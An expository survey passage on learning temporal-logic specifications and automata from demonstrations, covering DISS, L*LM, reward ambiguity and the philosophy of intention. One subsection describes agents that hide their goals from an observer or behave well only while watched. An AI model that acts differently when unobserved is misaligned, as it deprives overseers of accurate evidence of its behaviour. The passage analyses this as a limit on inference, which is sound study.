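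The method can also learn from failures if someone labels them. Shah and colleagues simulated 24 air-combat exercises, and an expert judged whether each had met three objectives. They compared the method with recurrent neural networks on exercises held back from training, using the F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses. With its better prior, the method scored 0.67, 0.71 and 0.88 on the three objectives, while the networks scored 0.53, 0.53 and 0.48. The networks were a weak baseline because they had largely learned to predict the most common outcome.

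The formulas show how the program reached its judgements and reveal some mistakes. For the objective of losing no more than a quarter of the friendly aircraft, the formula fitted to all 24 exercises included the correct limit. It also required the friendly side to shoot down three-quarters of the enemy fighters, which has nothing to do with the objective but often happened when the objective was met. A reader can spot and delete such a condition, which would be much harder in a neural network.

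### Treating a detour as evidence

A person who takes a longer route than necessary probably has a reason. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, build their method on this idea. They assume that the demonstrator completes the task while keeping some cost low, such as path length or the movement of a robot arm's joints. All the demonstrations must be successful, which is an advantage in robotics because nobody has to demonstrate a failure such as a collision, which can be unsafe.

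The demonstrator doesn't have to be perfect. The observer sets a limit, δ, on how wasteful a demonstration can be. If δ is 0.7, a demonstration may cost up to 1.7 times as much as the best path that follows the demonstrator's rules. If a demonstration costs 17 units, any path that costs less than 10 must break those rules, because otherwise the demonstration would exceed the limit.

The program uses this fact to reject formulas:

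1. Find a formula of the current size that the demonstrations satisfy and that every known counterexample breaks.
2. Look for a path that satisfies this formula and costs less than the limit allows.
3. If there is one, add it to the counterexamples and return to the first step.
4. If there is none, accept the formula.
5. If no formula of the current size is left, allow one more symbol or operator and start again.

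Chou and colleagues also learn where the basic facts are true, for example which part of a room counts as "at the tap". They use the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, a standard test for the best solution to a problem with constraints. At such a solution, each constraint either has no effect on the path or rules out small changes that would improve it. So if a path bends tightly round an empty patch of floor, its shape indicates where the edge of a forbidden region lies.

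In their main robot experiment, an arm with seven joints had to press a tap's button to fill a cup, grasp the cup and take it to a customer, holding it at a suitable angle from the moment it was grasped. The program recovered the correct formula from two human demonstrations recorded in virtual reality, in three rounds of about 30 minutes each. The first candidate allowed the arm to visit the button and the cup in either order and didn't enforce the angle early enough. The second corrected the angle but still allowed either order. More efficient paths that grasped the cup before pressing the button ruled out the second candidate, and the third was correct.

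The researchers had added a second cup and a hand-over area as distractions. Both demonstrations passed through the hand-over area, but the formula did not include it, because passing through it had not made the path longer. A method based only on what the demonstrations had in common might have included it.

Chou and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the program returns the shortest formula that explains the demonstrations. One assumption is that the program can always find a more efficient path if one exists. The arm's simplified motion makes this feasible, but for more complicated machines they use an approximate planner that can miss such paths. The other assumptions concern the demonstrator, and they would fail for someone who takes the scenic route for pleasure, because the observer would look for a rule that required that route.

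### Letting surprise guide the search

The methods so far either restrict the form of the goal or search with little guidance about which change to try next. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (DISS; Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) uses the demonstrations to suggest the next candidate goal. It keeps the causal-entropy model of the demonstrator from the previous section and turns the search into a series of problems with labelled examples.

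Their robot is again on the coloured grid, where the wind pushes it down with probability 1/32 on each move. It tries to move left, slips onto a blue tile, detours to a brown tile, and continues down. The recording stops before it reaches the charger. The observer already knows that the robot must avoid lava and reach yellow.

The search goes round the following loop:

1. Propose an automaton. A SAT solver lists the 20 smallest automata that agree with the labelled examples collected so far, and the program picks one at random, favouring small ones. In the first round there are no examples.
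2. Work out how an agent with that goal would behave, and how surprising the demonstration is under this model. Surprise is minus the natural logarithm of the demonstration's probability, so a probability of one in a thousand gives a surprise of about 6.9.
3. Consider each point where the robot could have left the demonstrated path. Calculate whether the demonstration would become less surprising if the alternatives there were worth more or less.
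4. Choose a point where this matters and generate a path that leaves the demonstration there. If the alternatives should be worth less, take a path that the automaton counts as a success and relabel it a failure. If they should be worth more, relabel a failure as a success.
5. Add the relabelled path to the examples and propose another automaton.

In the example, the first proposal might be "avoid lava and recharge". Under this goal, the robot's detour to brown is surprising, because it could go straight from blue to yellow. The program therefore tentatively labels the direct path a failure. One of the simplest automata consistent with this label requires the robot to dry off before charging.

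A demonstration can also be surprising because it looks reckless. If a robot walks beside water on a windy day when it could easily have kept away, slipping in is probably not a disaster under its real goal. The program would then relabel as successes some of the paths that include a slip.

These labels are guesses, and some will be wrong. DISS handles this with simulated annealing, a search method that always accepts an improvement and sometimes accepts a change for the worse, though less often over time. Every ten rounds, it also returns to one of the best sets of examples found so far, which lets it abandon a bad guess.

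#### A price for complexity

To compare automata, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues define an energy:

U = size + θ · surprise

Size is the number of bits needed to write the automaton down, and θ sets the weight of surprise relative to size. An automaton with energy U has probability proportional to e^(−U), so lower energy makes it more probable. The size term favors simple goals, a preference that the 2018 method left to the choice of candidate class.

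In the experiments, θ was 1, so each extra bit has to make the demonstrations at least e (about 2.7) times as probable. A new rule that makes them a thousand times as probable lowers the surprise by 6.9, so it is worth including if it adds no more than six bits. If a second demonstration supports the rule just as strongly, the rule can add up to 13 bits. As with formulas, these figures depend on the encoding.

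#### What the search found

The incremental experiment used the single unfinished demonstration and considered only automata that included the rules about lava and charging. DISS found a probable automaton in fewer than 6 iterations. In the other experiment, DISS received two complete demonstrations and no rules, and searched all automata that read the four colours. At about the fifteenth iteration, it found that touching lava leads to permanent failure, and the energy dropped sharply.

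DISS found better automata in fewer iterations than two alternatives. One listed automata in order of size. The other relabelled paths as DISS does but chose at random where to leave the demonstration. The comparison with the second alternative suggests that measuring surprise at each point helps and that relabelling alone is not enough. The full DISS runs took about six minutes for the incremental experiment and nine for the other. Most of that time was spent working out how agents with each proposed goal would behave.

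In both experiments, the best automaton included the requirement to dry off between water and charging. The automata differed from the true one mainly in how they treated paths that continued after the robot reached a charger. Within the program's 15-step horizon, reaching the leftmost charger effectively ended the task, so the demonstrations gave little evidence of what should happen next. Many of the alternative automata had exactly the same energy.

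The researchers also simplified the examples to help the search. They deleted plain white tiles and treated several steps in a row on one colour as a single visit, which discourages goals that involve counting. They say that the randomised alternative needed this help to work, and they applied it to DISS as well. The experiments cover one small grid and one or two demonstrations, so they show that the guidance can work but not how well it works with many more symbols.

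A more technical difficulty arises when two actions have the same effect. In the corner of a grid, for example, moving left and moving down might both leave the robot where it is. The program could treat the action the robot didn't take as a rejected alternative and label the path that follows it a failure, even though that path is the demonstration itself. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues suggest assuming at first that all actions at a given point are equivalent, and separating two of them only when a proposed goal gives them different values.

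### Learning by asking

An observer who can ask questions faces an easier problem. In 1987, Dana Angluin published the L* algorithm, which learns an automaton from a teacher who answers two kinds of question. A membership query asks whether a sequence, such as blue then yellow, is acceptable. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed automaton is correct, and if it isn't, the teacher must supply a sequence that the automaton misclassifies. The number of membership queries grows only polynomially, so a good teacher removes the difficulty of learning from a fixed list of examples.

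A reinforcement learner can sometimes get these answers by experiment. *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2020) uses Angluin's algorithm to infer a reward machine with a finite set of reward values. To answer a membership query, the learner tries to produce the sequence in its environment and observes the rewards. To test a proposed machine, it trains on that machine and watches for rewards that the machine does not predict. In tests set in an office and a Minecraft-like world, Xu and colleagues report that their method reached the best policy at least 88.8 per cent faster than any of three alternatives.

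They also prove that such a machine can reproduce any history-dependent reward with finitely many values, provided that runs have a maximum length. The proof gives the machine separate states for every possible run, which essentially makes it a lookup table. The proof shows that a suitable machine exists, but it gives no reason to expect one small enough for a person to read.

Someone watching another agent usually can't use this method because it relies on rewards they don't have. With only demonstrations, they need another source of answers.

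#### A language model as the teacher

L*LM gets its answers from a language model that is given a description of the task. The program queries the model on whether a sequence of colours is a positive example, and the model works through the question before answering "yes", "no" or "unsure". A fixed grammar limits the final answer to these three options.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues first asked language models for a complete automaton, but the results had a seemingly random structure that bore little relation to the task. The models were often better at judging individual sequences. These were models available by 2024, and newer ones may well be better at writing automata directly. Asking only about sequences also ensures that the final result is a valid automaton that agrees with the examples supplied.

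A language model can't reliably confirm that a whole automaton is correct, so the program finds two small automata that agree with all the answers so far and asks the model about a sequence that one accepts and the other rejects. Each definite answer eliminates one of the two. The program repeats this until it reaches its question limit.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues report that letting the models answer "unsure" greatly improved performance. Without this option, the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were unsure and then gave a definite answer anyway, so the resulting automata contained rules that neither the description nor the examples supported. When a model answers "unsure", the program ignores the answer and asks another question.

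When the model is confidently wrong, the program keeps the mistake. It adds every definite answer to its labelled examples and stores the answer so that asking again gives the same result. This keeps the model's answers consistent with each other and with the examples that people have supplied. However, someone who sees a strange rule in the final automaton would have to trace it back to the answer that caused it.

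The program uses DISS to combine these answers with demonstrations. When DISS proposes that a path should count as a failure, the path becomes another labelled example, and the language model can help label sequences that the demonstrations leave open. In the running example, the person describing the task mentions the lava and the charger but forgets to say that a wet robot must dry off. The demonstrations supply the missing rule, because the robot detours to brown after slipping into the water.

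In the experiments, a description of the task made the correct automaton easier to learn, and allowing more questions improved the results further. Neither the description nor the demonstrations alone were enough to identify the correct automaton consistently. Language therefore reduced the number of demonstrations needed, though partly because whoever wrote the description did some of the work. One of the prompts stated all three rules explicitly, and a program that succeeds with such a prompt is mostly translating the goal rather than inferring it.

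### The methods compared

All five methods depend on people to provide the vocabulary. Chou and colleagues' program comes closest to an exception because it can learn the boundaries of regions, but it must be given the number of regions in advance. In the arm experiment, it also started with their approximate locations. None of the programs could have discovered the drying rule without being given a way to distinguish brown tiles from the rest of the floor.

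| Method | Assumption about the demonstrator | Goals it can represent | How it searches | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kasenberg and Scheutz | Breaks its rule less than random action would | Temporal-logic formulas that begin with "always" | Genetic programming | Several formulas that trade explanatory power against length |
| Shah and colleagues | Usually satisfies the rules in demonstrations labelled acceptable | Combinations of "always", "eventually" and "before" | Random sampling within templates | A probability distribution over formulas |
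| Chou and colleagues | Always succeeds, at close to the lowest cost | Temporal-logic formulas with time limits, and the shapes of regions | Shortest formulas first, with cheaper paths as counterexamples | A shortest formula that fits, with the regions it refers to |
| Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, DISS | Tends to choose actions that make success more likely | Any finite automaton over the given symbols | Relabels paths to make the demonstrations less surprising | Automata ranked by size and surprise |
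| Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, L*LM | Same as DISS, with a written description of the task | Any finite automaton over the given symbols | DISS combined with questions to a language model | An automaton that agrees with the labelled examples |

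## Why behaviour does not settle the goal

More demonstrations or a longer search can improve an observer's ranking of candidate goals. But some goals stay tied however much she sees, because agents with those goals would behave identically. Writing goals as logical conditions breaks only some of these ties.

### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

If a reward is zero everywhere, every path earns the same total. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia point out that every demonstration is then optimal, so this reward fits any behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the full set of rewards that make a given policy optimal. They then needed a further criterion to choose one of them, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. Even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note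 in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, catalogue the ways in which a reward can change without changing behaviour. In potential shaping, someone picks a number Φ for each state and replaces the reward R for a move from s to s′ with

R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

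where γ is the discount factor. Suppose Φ is 5 on blue tiles and 0 elsewhere, and γ is 0.9. Stepping onto a blue tile now earns an extra 4.5, and stepping off it on the next move costs 5. Discounting by one more move reduces that cost to 4.5, so the two cancel. Anyone reading the new reward might think that the robot loves getting wet and hates leaving the water, but its choices are the same as before.

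A reward may also depend on how a move turns out. Suppose a move north succeeds nine times out of ten and otherwise leaves the robot where it was. A reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure averages 0.9, as does a reward of 0 for success and 9 for failure. The robot can't choose the outcome, so it has the same reason to try the move in both cases.

Skalse and colleagues prove that these two changes account for all the remaining ambiguity if the observer knows a "soft" demonstrator's complete policy and how reliable the demonstrator is. A soft demonstrator sometimes makes bad choices, but makes worse ones less often. A perfect demonstrator reveals less, because the reward in states it never visits can be almost anything, as long as going there doesn't become worthwhile.

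This ambiguity is mostly harmless if a robot only has to do the same job on the same grid, but it matters once the floor changes. If somebody dries the floor so that the move north always succeeds, the two rewards above give 1 and 0 for it. A reward of −100 for succeeding and 909 for slipping also averages 0.9 on the slippery floor, but on the dry floor it gives −100 for every move north. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the transition probabilities have changed, a reward that fits the original behaviour perfectly can have any average value under the new ones. The result depends on letting rewards vary with the outcome of a move.

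### What a yes-or-no goal settles

A specification has no scale to infer, because a trace either satisfies it or doesn't. Potential shaping causes no ambiguity either, because it only moves reward between the steps of a trace, and a specification applies to the whole trace.

The logical counterpart of the zero reward is "true", the condition that every trace satisfies. Under the maximum-entropy models, an agent with this goal acts at random, so "true" ranks below any goal that makes the demonstrations more probable than random action does. The same model of the demonstrator would also count against the zero reward, so this is not an advantage of logical conditions over rewards.

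A weaker ambiguity about outcomes remains. Suppose a task lasts one move, and only the move north is slippery, succeeding half the time. Two equally determined robots, one that wants to reach the northern tile and one that wants to slip while trying, will attempt the move equally often. If the move succeeded nine times out of ten, the first would attempt it more often than the second, because an attempt would be much more likely to end in success than in a slip.

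The demonstrations still do not determine the content of the goal. If only ten traces are possible and the demonstrations include three of them, 2⁷ = 128 specifications contain all three. A preference for narrow or short conditions can rank these 128, but the demonstrations are equally consistent with all of them.

### A goal and its negation

On its own, the 2018 score can't tell a goal from its negation. Suppose the demonstrator reaches the charger in nine runs out of ten and a random robot reaches it in 5 per cent of runs. The score for "reach the charger" is

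10 × [0.9 · ln(0.9/0.05) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.95)] ≈ 23.8

For "never reach the charger", the demonstrator's rate is 0.1 and the random rate is 0.95. The two terms in the brackets swap places, and the score is again 23.8. Being good at reaching the charger and being terrible at avoiding it therefore explain the demonstrator's behaviour equally well.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues call this symmetry "undesirable". It breaks if the observer assumes that the demonstrator does at least as well as random action. Assuming that the demonstrator succeeds 90 per cent of the time also breaks it, but that is a stronger assumption of the same kind.

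The causal model has the same symmetry, because almost any two numbers can represent success and failure in it. Using 0 for success and 1 for failure gives the reward for the negated goal. An agent with that reward and a negative θ avoids the negated goal, so it behaves exactly like the original agent. The observer therefore has to require that θ is positive.

This assumption is usually sensible, but it can fail. To reverse a trailer to the left, a driver has to start by steering to the right. A beginner who always steers the intuitive way will send the trailer in the wrong direction more often than someone who turns the wheel at random. An observer who relied on the assumption would wrongly conclude that the beginner wanted the trailer to go in that direction.

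### Goals and irrationality

To understand the beginner, the observer has to work out both what he wants and how he turns that into action. Armstrong and Mindermann call the second part a planner in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). The planner turns a reward into a policy, and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. Any planner and reward that together produce the observed policy fit the evidence perfectly.

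The argument is about rewards, but it also applies to logical conditions. Suppose the robot always goes round the lava to the charger. Each row of the table gives a goal that would explain everything the robot does.

| Goal | Planner |
|---|---|
| Charge without touching lava | Chooses actions that make success likely |
| Touch lava or never charge | Chooses actions that make success unlikely |
| In each state, do what the robot in fact does | Takes whichever action scores best right now |
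| No goal | Follows a fixed policy whatever the goal |

Armstrong and Mindermann prove in one line that any reward is compatible with any policy. For any policy, there is a planner that ignores its reward and always produces that policy. Watching the agent in more environments can resolve much of the ordinary ambiguity of rewards, but it doesn't necessarily resolve this one. If a machine tries to act on a person's behalf without assuming anything about the planner, then whatever it does, some reward compatible with the person's behaviour makes its loss at least half as large as the worst possible loss.

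The usual remedy is Occam's razor, which favours the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it fails here, from four premises:

1. The observer knows exactly what the agent would do in every state.
2. The simplicity of a pair is the length of the shortest program that outputs it.
3. The programming language is "reasonable", so that basic operations, such as putting a minus sign in front of a goal and a planner, take little code.
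4. The pair that people would endorse contains a lot of information that is not in the policy.

The first three premises imply that none of the strange pairs can have a program much longer than the right pair's. Adding a few lines to a program for any pair that fits, including the right one, produces the third row of the table. The added lines run the planner, record the resulting policy and give a reward of 1 for each action in it. A similar addition produces the fourth row, and two minus signs turn the first row into the second.

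The fourth premise implies that the right pair is complex. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of such a person must specify how strong the effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational. Judgements vary between cultures, and some people change their minds after hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conjecture, but do not prove, that the policy alone doesn't determine which behaviour reflects preference and which reflects bias.

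"Not much longer" is also a weaker result than it sounds. If each extra bit halves a pair's probability, a pair ten bits shorter than another is about a thousand times as probable. The proofs are therefore consistent with simplicity strongly favouring the right pair, but they give no reason to expect it. If the fourth premise is true, simplicity favours the strange pairs.

One reply is to choose a language in which the right pair is short. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that such languages exist, but choosing one requires already knowing the right pair. Another reply is to assume that people are roughly rational and make random mistakes. That assumption is too strong, because many human mistakes are systematic, and an observer who sees the same mistake repeatedly will take it for a preference. A third reply is to treat biases as sensible shortcuts for a brain with limited computing power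 in the environments where humans evolved. This might provide a way to infer the planner, but Armstrong and Mindermann consider it extremely difficult in practice and object that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

The best reply is that people infer each other's goals all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions about what others tend to want and how they go wrong. They hope that a small number of these "normative assumptions", together with enough data, will be sufficient. The methods for inferring specifications already rely on such assumptions. The causal-entropy model is a planner with a single adjustable number, θ, and requiring θ to be positive rules out the second row of the table. These assumptions may be close enough to the truth for a robot whose planning software the observer can read, but they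 are a guess when applied to a person.

### What the test world leaves out

Demonstrations on a grid without lava give no evidence about whether the agent is trying to avoid lava. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia note that a different set of traces satisfies a description such as "avoid lava" in each world. On a grid without lava, every trace satisfies it, so the demonstrations fit "reach the charger" and "reach the charger and never touch lava" equally well.

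A prior that prefers short formulas will favour the more dangerous of the two. At four bits per symbol, "at least once on yellow" takes 8 bits, and adding "always off red" brings the total to 24. The demonstrations are equally probable under both, so the 16-bit difference leaves the observer 65,536 to 1 in favour of the formula that lets the robot enter lava, even though she has no evidence that this is allowed.

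Logic makes this gap easier to find. With a numerical reward, a range of values for lava remains possible, whereas if two formulas don't agree in every possible world, a solver can describe one where they differ. An observer can therefore learn that her two leading candidates differ on lava, and ask for a demonstration near it.

Sometimes the relevant feature is present but doesn't affect the best plan. Suppose the grid has lava, but the quickest and safest route to the charger goes nowhere near it. A perfect robot will take this route whether or not its goal includes avoiding lava. A clumsy robot is more informative. If it would stray onto lava in 10 per cent of runs without that goal, but almost never with it, then 20 lava-free runs favour the goal of avoiding lava by about 8 to 1, and 44 by about 100 to 1.

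Skalse and colleagues find a similar effect when people compare pairs of paths. With unlimited data, noisy comparisons can reveal more about a reward than perfect ones, because people make fewer mistakes when the difference in value is large. They warn that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. Watching the agent in several environments is a safer way to reduce the ambiguity.

### Facts the observer cannot express

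Suppose brown had been missing from the colours available to the observer in the 2018 experiment. The detour to the brown tile would have looked like a detour across plain floor. The search would still have returned the highest-scoring candidate, with no sign that the true rule was not among the candidates.

The observer could be misled even more if she can express a fact that happens to coincide with the missing one. If all the brown tiles are next to the left wall, and she can express "next to the left wall" but not "brown", she may learn that a wet robot must go to the left wall before charging. This rule fits every demonstration on that grid. On a grid with brown tiles in the middle, a robot following the rule would go to the wrong place and could then charge while still wet.

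Expressing goals as logical conditions changes this problem but does not fully solve it. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues note that DISS, unlike traditional inverse reinforcement learning, does not require specifying in advance which parts of the past matter. However, it still depends on the symbols it is given.

Comparing candidates can't reveal a gap in the vocabulary, since one always ranks first. A better test is whether the demonstrations would be typical of an agent with the winning goal. If every path includes a long detour that such an agent would hardly ever make, the observer's vocabulary probably lacks a term it needs. This test would detect that brown tiles are missing from the vocabulary, but it would miss the problem with the left wall because the rule about the wall explains the detours.

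### When the goal is known but the beliefs are not

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that an observer who knows an agent's goal may still be unable to predict what it will do next, even under generous assumptions. Their agent acts as if it has a causal model of the world, a set of rules for how each variable depends on others. It always chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model. The agent is also "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about the effects of each decision are correct in the environment where the observer watches it. The observer sees the utility itself, so she doesn't have to infer the goal.

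In the main example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B, aiming for as many patients as possible to recover. Blood pressure has two possible levels. Among the 40 per cent of patients at level 1, A works for half and B works for all. Now suppose every patient also takes a drug that sets blood pressure to level 1. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that fit the original data exactly but predict different outcomes once patients take the drug, even though B seems the obvious choice.

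| Situation | Recover with A | Recover with B | Better treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients naturally at level 1 | 50% | 100% | B |
| Everyone set to level 1, first model | 20% | 80% | B |
| Everyone set to level 1, second model | 80% | 40% | A |

The data don't show whether blood pressure itself makes B work or is only a sign of something else about the patient, such as fitness. The observer doesn't know which of these the AI believes, so she can't tell which treatment it will choose.

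She can still put limits on the AI's preference. Nothing changes for the 40 per cent of patients who were already at level 1, so B still cures all of them and A cures half, which is 40 and 20 per cent of all patients. The AI could believe anything about the other 60 per cent. If it thinks A would cure all of them and B none, B's advantage is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. If it thinks the reverse, B's advantage is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The true value lies between these limits, and because the range includes zero, she can't rule out either treatment.

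The range narrows as the new situation becomes more like the old one. With the same success rates, the observer could rule out A if more than two-thirds of the original patients had been at level 1. Bellot and colleagues also prove that observing an agent grounded in several environments tightens the limits, and that knowing the causal structure can help too. But if the observer knows only that something about blood pressure will change, and not how, she can't rule out any decision.

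They then relax the assumption that the observer can see the real goal. Suppose the AI has its own idea of recovery, which agrees with the official measure in at least 90 per cent of the cases the measure counts as recoveries. B's advantage could then be anywhere from −0.64 to 0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the AI's idea relates to the official measure, the advantage could be anywhere from −1 to 1, and the observed behaviour provides no information about the choice.

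An observer can't answer some questions about the agent's beliefs from its behaviour, even if the environment stays the same. Under one definition, a decision is fair if the patient would have done equally well had he belonged to a different group. Bellot and colleagues prove that any behaviour is compatible with an AI that believes its decisions are fair in this sense, so an observer can't conclude from behaviour alone that the AI believes it is being unfair.

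Writing the goal as "the patient recovers" would not narrow any of these ranges, since the uncertainty is about the agent's beliefs. Methods for inferring specifications avoid this problem by assuming that the demonstrator and the observer share a model of the environment. Under this assumption, a demonstrator who wrongly believes that a bridge is safe will appear to want to fall into the river.

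### Demonstrators who know they are watched

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues define their problem in terms of "a teacher attempting to demonstrate some unknown specification". A teacher may exaggerate to make the goal clearer, but a competitor may have reason to hide it. If the forklift driver knows a rival wants the same charger, she might head for the loading bay and turn towards the charger at the last moment. The causal model treats each move towards the loading bay as evidence that she wants to go there. Chou and colleagues' program, which treats detours as evidence of a rule, might infer that she has to visit the loading bay before charging.

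An agent can also hide a goal by achieving it no more often than it would by acting randomly. If a robot reaches the charger at exactly the chance rate, the 2018 score for "reach the charger" is zero, the same as for no goal at all. To hide the goal this way, the robot has to give up most of its visits to the charger. Hiding it is even harder under the causal model, because the robot's individual moves also have to look random.

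Behaving well only while watched is much easier than behaving well all the time. Temporal logic can express both "always off red" and "whenever watched, off red", provided that "watched" is one of the atomic propositions. The robot is watched at every step of every recorded demonstration, so the two rules are true of exactly the same recorded traces. Adding more such demonstrations does not change the odds between the two rules, just as demonstrations on a grid without lava cannot show whether the robot avoids lava.

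This time, a prior for short formulas favours the innocent reading. The conditional rule has two more symbols, which at four bits each makes it 256 times less probable. But that number depends only on the length of the formula, not on how often agents behave differently when nobody is looking. To get evidence about that, someone would have to record the robot while it believes it is alone.

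## Whether an inferred condition is an intention

Suppose the observer has found the right formula for the robot: always stay off red, visit yellow at least once, and never charge while wet. The formula classifies every possible path as a success or failure just as the robot's designers would. Jha and Rushby would call this formula the robot's intention, but intentions seem to do more than separate success from failure.

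The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) begins with three uses of the word. The forklift driver can intend to do something later, such as charge the forklift tonight. She can act with a further intention, as when she drives to the loading door to charge the forklift. And she can do something intentionally, such as turn the wheel. Philosophers disagree about which of these is basic. An inferred formula comes closest to a further intention, because it is meant to state the purpose of what the agent is already doing.

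### Intentions as parts of plans

Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, starts with intentions for the future, which help people coordinate what they do. On his account, an intention has three effects on later thinking:

- It sets problems. If the driver intends to charge the forklift tonight, she has to work out how, and she fills in her partial plan as the evening approaches.
- It excludes incompatible options, such as lending the forklift out for the night.
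- It resists reconsideration. She doesn't reopen the question every few minutes, though she might if the depot caught fire.

Ordinary desires don't exclude one another in this way. Bratman can want to play basketball today and to finish his paper, even though he knows he can't do both. But he would be irrational if he intended to do both, because a plan he believes is impossible is useless for coordination.

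An intention can also settle a choice that the agent's desires leave open. If two brown tiles are equally close to a wet robot, using either one satisfies the formula. A robot that plans has to pick one and stick with it, or it may keep turning back. Its decision to use the left-hand tile would be an intention in Bratman's sense, but the formula doesn't include that decision.

Bratman also argues that people can do something intentionally without intending to do it. He imagines playing two difficult video games at once, one with each hand. Hitting either target earns a reward, but he knows the games are linked so that he can't hit both. He hits target 1 through skill, and so hits it intentionally. If that meant he intended to hit target 1, he must also have intended to hit target 2, because he was trying equally hard at both. These two intentions would conflict with what he knows, yet his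 strategy is sensible. Bratman concludes that he intends only to try for each target. An observer who inferred "hit target 1 or target 2" would be right about what counts as success, but would be wrong to treat either half as a separate intention.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hugh McCann objects that this account multiplies states that resemble intentions. One alternative is that the player does intend to hit each target, and that the demand for consistency can sometimes be outweighed.

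Philosophers also disagree about why anyone should stick to an intention. Bratman originally answered that people who do so get more of what they want in the long run. But if that benefit gives them a reason for each planned action, then deciding to do something foolish can give them a reason to do it. If the benefit doesn't give them such a reason, they may still have good reason to cultivate a habit that sometimes makes them act irrationally. Bratman later added that consistent plans are part of governing oneself, which is valuable in itself. He also adopted the view that someone who intends an end but not the necessary means can become consistent by giving up the end.

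### Choice with commitment

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, turned these ideas into a formal logic. They define intention using simpler notions such as belief and goal, and define commitment by when an agent may drop a goal. In outline, an agent has a persistent goal if it believes something is not yet true, wants it to become true, and keeps this goal until it believes the goal has been achieved or never can be. A weaker version also lets the agent drop the goal when its reason for having it disappears. An intention is a persistent goal that the agent is committed to achieving through its own actions.

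In the notation used for the robot, the rule for dropping a goal would be

H(drops the goal ⇒ (believes it achieved ∨ believes it impossible ∨ believes the reason has gone))

So temporal logic can express commitment. But the atomic propositions here are about the agent's beliefs and goals, whereas the observer's are about coloured tiles. She could learn everything about which tiles the robot should visit without learning when it would give up.

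On this account, an agent that intends an outcome believes the outcome is possible and doesn't believe it will fail to achieve it. The agent need not intend every side effect it expects. The driver may know that charging the forklift will raise the depot's electricity bill, but if the electricity turns out to be free tonight, she won't look for another way to raise the bill. An intention also need not be pleasant. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gives the example of people who intend to exercise but don't want to. Many philosophers would reply that such people do want to exercise in the sense that matters for action, even if they don't feel like it.

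A specification has some of these features but lacks others.

| Feature of an intention | Whether a specification has it |
|---|---|
| Sets problems for planning | Yes, for an agent that can plan, but it omits the means the agent has already chosen |
| Excludes incompatible options | Yes, because a solver can check whether two conditions can hold together |
| Resists reconsideration | No, the formula is the same for a stubborn agent and a fickle one |
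| Leads to another attempt after failure | Partly, because it shows whether the task is complete, but not whether the agent would try again |
| Depends on the agent's beliefs | No, the formula is about the tiles themselves |

The first two features support Jha and Rushby's case for logic, since they come from the form of the condition. The others depend on how an agent holds the condition. Bratman notes a similar ambiguity in the word "plan", which can mean an abstract structure or the state of mind of someone who has adopted it. A specification is an abstract structure, so it can describe the content of an intention but is not itself an intention.

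### The same outcome for different reasons

Even as a description of content, a formula can fail to distinguish what an agent intends from what it only foresees as a side effect. Philosophers often illustrate this distinction with two bomber pilots. The terror bomber attacks a school because he expects the children's deaths to frighten the enemy into surrender. The strategic bomber attacks a munitions factory next to the school, knowing that the explosion will kill the children. Both raids cause the same deaths and both pilots foresee them, but only the terror bomber intends them, as a means to surrender.

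Bratman's three effects help distinguish the pilots. If the children leave on a trip before the raid, the terror bomber has to wait or find another target, but the strategic bomber can fly as planned. The terror bomber's plan also rules out warning the school, while the strategic bomber's plan rules it out only if the warning would alert the factory's defences. A formula that requires "factory destroyed and children dead" may be true of every raid the strategic bomber flies, but it wrongly makes the deaths part of his goal.

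The distinction matters for the doctrine of double effect, an ethical principle that permits some actions with bad effects. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) summarises its conditions: the agent must intend the good effects, the agent must not intend the bad ones as an end or a means, and the good must outweigh the bad. Lawyers also use a broader notion, indirect intent, which covers side effects that are almost certain to occur, so in that sense the strategic bomber intends the deaths too.

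In everyday use, "intentionally" is also broader than "intends". In a case the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts from Elizabeth Anscombe, a man paid to pump water into a house keeps pumping after he realises the water is poisoned. He poisons the inhabitants intentionally, although he neither intends nor wants to harm them.

The robot raises the same problem without the moral stakes. Suppose the wind blows it onto a blue tile in every demonstration. The observer might then infer

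H ¬red ∧ O blue ∧ O brown ∧ O yellow

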